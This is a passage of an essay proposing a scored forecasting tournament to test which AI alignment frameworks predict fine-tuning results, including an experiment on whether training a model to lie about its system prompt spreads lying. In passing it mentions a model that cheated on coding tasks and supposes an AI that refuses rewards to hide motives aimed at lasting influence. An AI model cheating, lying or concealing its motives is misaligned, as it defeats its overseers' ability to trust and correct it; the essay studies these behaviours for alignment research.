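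The benefit is even less clear in open-ended conversation. Chen and colleagues had another model hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on the full data raised the average rating by 0.13 and training on the filtered data raised it by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model may choose a bad answer from a list but not volunteer it in conversation, or it may behave badly only in long conversations unlike any multiple-choice question. A forecaster that learns from multiple-choice results can therefore predict those results accurately and still predict poorly how the model treats its users.

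The forecasts also cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Language models wrote most of the flawed examples, which probably makes the flaws more uniform and easier to recognize than those in real data. Chen and colleagues have not tested the system on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The model produces those answers during training, so a forecaster can't read them beforehand.

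## How could a tournament show which alignment frameworks carry information?

Researchers could test alignment frameworks by having people forecast the results of the same experiments with and without each framework. A framework carries information about an experiment if forecasts made with it give the actual outcome a higher probability than forecasts made without it. Alignment researchers don't seem to have held such a tournament, so this design is a proposal. Most of its parts are already used in earthquake forecasting, consciousness research and social science.

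### Counting in bits

For a series of $n$ experiments, the information gain is

$$\text{information gain} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{framework},\,i}}{p_{\text{baseline},\,i}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This is the difference in logarithmic scores again, but base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. One bit means that the framework's users gave the outcome twice the baseline's probability.

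A total of 4.3 bits means that the whole series of results was about 20 times as probable under the framework's forecasts as under the baseline's. As *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales* explains, this ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds between two models. Someone who started with a 10% chance that the framework's probabilities were right and a 90% chance that the baseline's were should raise the framework's chance to 69%.

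Odds of 20 to 1 are a convenient target because of a betting result that *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) illustrates with coin tosses. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and each experiment multiplies the total by the ratio in the formula. If the baseline's probabilities are right, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often anyone checks the total, so the organizers can stop as soon as a framework reaches the target.

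How long that takes depends on how much the forecasts differ. If the framework's probability $q$ is right and the baseline's is $b$, the average gain per experiment is

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{b} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-b}$$

With 60% against 50%, this is $0.6 \times 0.263 - 0.4 \times 0.322 = 0.029$ bits.

| Framework's forecast (correct) | Baseline's forecast | Average gain per experiment (bits) | Experiments to reach 20 to 1 |
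|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.029 | 149 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.119 | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.278 | 16 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.531 | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.536 | 2 |

These are averages, so a careful organizer would plan for bad luck. When one forecast is 90% and the other is 50%, eight experiments produce odds of 20 to 1 only if all eight turn out as predicted, which has a 43% chance. With 13 experiments, the odds still reach 20 to 1 if there are two misses, and the chance of reaching them rises to 87%. When the forecasts are 60% and 50%, it takes about 290 experiments to have an 80% chance of reaching those odds. So the organizers should look for experiments on which the frameworks disagree strongly.

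Someone who forecasts 90% when the true chance is 70% predicts the right direction but still scores, on average, 0.10 bits per experiment worse than a baseline forecast of 50%. If a framework's users are always overconfident, the organizers could use results from earlier experiments to decide how far to shrink their forecasts toward the baseline.

### Earthquakes as a precedent

Seismologists already compare models by their information gain per earthquake. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes four testing centers on four continents that had evaluated more than 400 models and versions of models. Modelers must specify their forecasts completely before the test period starts. The earthquake data come from an agreed source, and nobody may reinterpret them afterwards.

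In California, the locations of past earthquakes, especially the many small ones, predicted moderate and strong earthquakes over 5 to 10 years better than many models based on faults or tectonics. Early physics-based models of aftershocks also did badly in a test on a 1992 earthquake. But the next generation did much better on a later sequence in New Zealand, so a loss to simple statistics wasn't the end of the theory. (Both of these aftershock tests used past earthquakes, which makes them weaker evidence than real forecasts.)

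Schorlemmer and colleagues consider a lack of data their main limitation, because they have to wait for earthquakes, but alignment researchers can run more experiments whenever they like.

### The design, step by step

1. Advocates of each framework write a brief of a few pages that a newcomer could use to make forecasts.
2. Anyone may propose experiments. An independent team collects rough forecasts and chooses the experiments on which the frameworks disagree most, plus a few at random.
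3. The team fixes the model, the training data, the test questions, the number of runs and the list of possible outcomes. It also decides what happens if a run fails.
4. The advocates and other forecasters give a probability for every outcome. The advocates add their assumptions and how sure they are of each.
5. After the deadline, the team runs the experiments and scores everyone, including the baselines.

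Step 2 includes random experiments because a framework might do well on unusual disagreements but add nothing to forecasts of everyday research.

Consciousness researchers have tried much of this. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two rival theories by measuring brain activity in 256 people. Advocates of both theories agreed in advance which results would count as a pass or a fail, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. The results challenged central claims of both theories. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the team declined to give a verdict, and supporters of one theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

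Probabilities would have helped here, because a pass-or-fail test can't rank two theories that both fail. If one side had given the observed result a 20% chance and the other 1%, both would have failed, but this one experiment would still favor the first side by 20 to 1.

*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such scoring. Its experiments test whether people misjudge distances, areas and movement near the eye's blind spot. The leading proponents of three theories registered the direction they predicted for each effect, their reasons, and whether their confidence was low, medium or high. The researchers plan to turn these predictions into statistical models and compare how probable the data are under each model, a method from *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial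 Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023). However, Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that none of the theories specifies how large the effects should be.

### Hedges, easy questions and vague frameworks

In the blind spot study, advocates of one theory were highly confident that the result would be "no change OR a modest decrease". Organizers who use a logarithmic score don't need to forbid such a hedge, because it gains less than a more specific forecast that turns out to be right. Suppose the baseline gives one third each to a decrease, no change and an increase. An advocate who puts 48% on a decrease and 48% on no change gains 0.5 bits if either happens. One who puts 90% on no change and 5% on a decrease gains 1.4 bits if nothing changes, but loses 2.7 bits if there is a decrease.

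Forecasters also gain little from easy questions. If the baseline already gives a result a 95% chance, raising the forecast to 99% gains 0.06 bits if the result occurs and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Advocates could still skip questions that look risky. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) lists missing forecasts as a common problem in comparing earthquake models. One solution is to fill each gap with the baseline's forecast, which gains nothing, and to publish how many questions each framework's advocates answered.

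A harder problem is that many frameworks have never been used to make a numerical forecast. In an online discussion of the maze-solving network, a defender of shard theory wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if a more advanced training algorithm produced a mouse that reaches the cheese more than 90% of the time. A commenter offered to bet on that result at even odds. If "somewhat surprised" means 30%, a win would put the commenter 0.7 bits ahead of the defender. If it means 10%, the lead would be 2.3 bits.

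As with any vague theory, the organizers could check whether several advocates of a framework independently give similar probabilities. If they don't, its supporters can't claim the result as a success for the framework.

Some researchers expect training to generalize in strange ways that nobody can foresee in detail. One of them commented that emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier, though they didn't claim to have foreseen its particular form. If these researchers are right, no framework should forecast much better than the base rate. If one repeatedly did so in the tournament, that would be evidence against their view.

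### Can software choose the experiments?

In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) had language models argue for three theories of how people sort things into categories. The models proposed experiments, and the system ran the one it expected to most reduce uncertainty about which theory was right. If two theories are equally plausible and imply a 90% and a 10% chance of a given result, testing for that result reduces this uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average. If they imply 60% and 50%, the average reduction is only 0.007 bits.

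The "participants" were simulations of one of the theories, so the researchers knew which theory was correct. With clean data, the system always identified it. When the researchers replaced some of the participants' answers with random ones, the system still identified one theory every time, but it could no longer identify another once more than 10% of the answers were random. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the program that turned the theories into models wrote some kinds of model better than others.

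An alignment tournament could be biased in the same way, and its organizers could check for this before starting. They would simulate results from each framework's own probabilities and count how often that framework scored best. If a framework rarely won even in simulations where its probabilities were correct, the organizers would need different experiments or more of them.

### Separating the theory from the skill of its holders

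The meaning of a gain depends on the baseline. The organizers could use the base rate in similar experiments, the result for a smaller model trained on the same data, a language model's forecast, or the average forecast of researchers who reject the framework. They should record all four and name one in advance as the main comparison.

None of them separates a good theory from a good forecaster. Advocates may predict experiments well because they have run hundreds of them, and would do so whatever they believed. To address this, the team recruits forecasters with some knowledge of machine learning and randomly gives each one a brief on one framework, a brief on a rival framework, or an equally long text about ordinary fine-tuning practice. Everyone then forecasts the same experiments. Because the texts are assigned at random, a lasting difference in scores between the groups must come from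 the texts.

Suppose people's average scores over 20 experiments have a standard deviation of 0.4 bits, and a useful brief improves the score by 0.2 bits per experiment. That is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, so the usual formula gives about 63 people per group. But this calculation treats the 20 experiments as fixed, and a framework may happen to suit them. To reduce that risk, organizers would have to add different experiments rather than more people.

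Language models make such comparisons much easier, because the organizers can give the same model each brief. Chen and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 48.8% on a version of their test where guessing scores 50% when it had only a description and training examples. When it was also given their system's four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the full system. The signals were measurements rather than a theory, but organizers could give the model a framework's brief instead.

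A brief tests a framework as beginners apply it. Experienced advocates may get more out of the framework, so the organizers should also publish the advocates' gains. If advocates gain and readers of their brief don't, the advantage comes from skill or from knowledge that the advocates haven't managed to write down.

### An example: does one kind of lie spread?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this persona account, training on an answer should make the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

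Marks and colleagues apply this to system prompts, the often confidential instructions that developers give a model. Developers may want to train the model not to reveal these instructions. It could learn to answer that it doesn't know what they are, which is a lie, or that it can't say. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie will make the Assistant more willing to lie.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a rival framework. A forecaster using it considers which motivations would lead to the behavior that training reinforces, and which of those are likely for other reasons, such as simplicity or the model's earlier training. Both a general willingness to lie and a narrow habit of denying knowledge of system prompts would produce the trained answers. The post allows for motivations that are active only in some situations, and mentions a model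 that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. It also gives reasons why training might favor broader motivations, so a forecaster has to weigh those reasons against the possibility of narrower ones.

A third forecast follows from the similarity account that Li and colleagues defend. If misbehavior appears mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, training a model on lies about system prompts should have little effect on its answers about distant subjects.

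To test this, the team would write 1,000 conversations in which a user asks about a secret system prompt, in two versions that differ only in the assistant's reply. In one version the assistant claims not to know, and in the other it declines to say. The team would train several copies of the same model on each version, using different random starting points, and then ask each copy 200 questions on unrelated subjects where a lie would be convenient, such as whether it checked a calculation. The outcome is the rate of lying after training on "I don't know" minus the rate after training on "I can't say".

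The probabilities below are invented for illustration, since none of these sources gives any. The behavioral selection forecast assumes a 30% chance of a broad motivation and a 70% chance of a narrow one. A rise of at least 5 points would be 80% likely with a broad motivation and 15% likely with a narrow one, so the overall chance of such a rise is about 35%.

| Forecast | At least 5 points more lying | Within 5 points | At least 5 points less lying |
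|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Persona selection | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Behavioral selection | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Similarity | 15% | 80% | 5% |

These are the information gains over the baseline, in bits:

| Framework | If lying rises | If little changes | If lying falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | 1.49 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Behavioral selection | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Similarity | −0.74 | 0.19 | 0 |

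If the persona forecast is right, it gains an average of 0.64 bits over the baseline per experiment, so about seven independent experiments of this kind would favor it by 20 to 1. The similarity account can gain only 0.19 bits because the baseline already predicts little change. To test it fairly, the team should add experiments where the baseline predicts that misbehavior will spread and the similarity account implies that it won't.

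The choice of test questions matters as much as the training data. All three accounts would lead us to expect more lying about other confidential documents, so asking about those would hardly separate them. Insecure code would also be a poor choice, because the result is already well known and Marks and colleagues wrote their account partly to explain it.

Their article also shows why the advocates should write down their assumptions. It attributes some of the stranger behavior of AI assistants to the limits of the underlying model, which may be playing a character badly. If lying didn't spread, a supporter could say that the model was too weak to play a consistent liar. The team can check this beforehand by asking the untrained model to play one. If it can, supporters can't use that excuse.

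The same trained models could help test another account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can both change the Assistant and damage a model's ability to play distinct characters. The team could ask each model to play an honest accountant and a con artist, then measure how different the two characters' answers are. The answers should become more alike if that ability has collapsed, but stay about as different as before if only the Assistant has changed.

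A tournament couldn't include some questions until the frameworks make predictions about them. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can fully explain the model's behavior.

### Twenty experiments or one?

Repeating the lying experiment on 20 models would not give 20 independent tests. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a whole model, the relation between what it learns in one domain and how far this spreads to another is roughly the same across model families and sizes. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.8, the 20 results contain about as much information as $20/(1 + 19 \times 0.8) = 1.2$ independent ones. Adding up the gains as if the results were independent could make one lucky guess look like overwhelming evidence.

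The organizers can avoid this by running related experiments one at a time and letting everyone see each result before forecasting the next. Suppose the persona forecast gains 1.49 bits on the first model. The baseline forecaster then raises the probability of the same result in the second model from 25% to 85%. If persona selection implies 90%, being right again gains only 0.08 bits. The total still measures the framework's advantage over the whole series, without counting the same insight 20 times.

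Exceptions to a known pattern are more useful. The same study found that updating only a model's last three layers could teach it the trained behavior without the spread of unsafe behavior. A framework that implied this result before it was known would have scored much better than a baseline that extended the usual pattern. New datasets are also more useful than new models, because Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in their results than the model or the type of failure did.

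### Claims about systems that don't exist yet

Many alignment frameworks are mainly about AI systems far more capable than today's, so their supporters may object that experiments on present systems are irrelevant. The case for studying present systems is uncertain. *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls this work "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble current ones. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the model as quite predictive in the short to medium term, but says the original post should have made clearer that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as the AI reflects on them.

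The objection is fair, but if no result from a current model could count against a framework, its supporters can't cite such results as evidence for it either.

Some claims about future systems have implications that researchers can test as models improve. The behavioral selection post describes tests in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. An AI that wants reward should accept, even if the developers then train the tendency away, while one that wants lasting influence should refuse so as to avoid revealing its motives. Supporters of these claims could forecast how often each new generation of models will accept, starting with models that nobody has trained yet. A framework that predicts no change until some threshold would gain nothing from such forecasts before then, but its supporters could at least state the threshold.

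### Leaks and costs

Advocates who work at AI companies may have seen unpublished results. The independent team should therefore design the final version of each experiment itself and run it only after the deadline. Forecasters should declare any similar results they know of, and the team could separately score their forecasts on the questions those results bear on. For language models, the team should take the same precautions against leaked answers as in other forecasting tests.

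*Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that tests of this kind take years and millions of dollars, cover only a few of the more than two dozen theories of consciousness, and may not eliminate any, because theorists revise their theories in the meantime. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than brain imaging. Chen and colleagues' 5,000 questions required at least 300 fine-tuning runs, since each run could answer at most 16 of them. If each person in three groups of 63 made 20 forecasts at five minutes apiece, the forecasting would take about 315 hours and cost roughly $16,000 at $50 an hour.

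The advocates' patience may be the scarcer resource. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 joint projects between scientific opponents. The scholars reported only minor personal conflicts but more work at the start than in ordinary collaborations, and the projects rarely produced a clear winner. All 29 had finished their projects, so the survey probably makes the process look easier than it is.

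### Would a prediction market do the job?

Alignment researchers have discussed prediction markets on the forum LessWrong for years. One complained that nearly all the AI markets were about when AI would reach some level of ability, which didn't help anyone decide what to work on. This researcher wanted markets on questions such as which interpretability papers would hold up and whether shard theory had any substance. People who worked on forecasting sites offered to help, and several commenters agreed that good questions were scarcer than good answers.

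A reader then opened markets on four research programs. Traders bet on whether that reader would judge, four years later, that each program had produced something important. Another commenter objected that the outcomes depended heavily on how many important results the whole field would produce. A program's price could rise just because traders expected more money and people to enter alignment research, even if they thought no better of the program's ideas.

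Such markets could help researchers decide what to read, but they mix a framework's accuracy with its popularity and one person's taste. A market on the lying experiment would avoid this, because the team would settle it by counting lies. It still wouldn't show whether the traders' success came from a framework or from experience, since traders choose what to read and what to bet on. Markets were only slightly more accurate than surveys at predicting replication results, so the organizers could start with a scored survey, which makes random assignment simple, and add a market later if they have money left.
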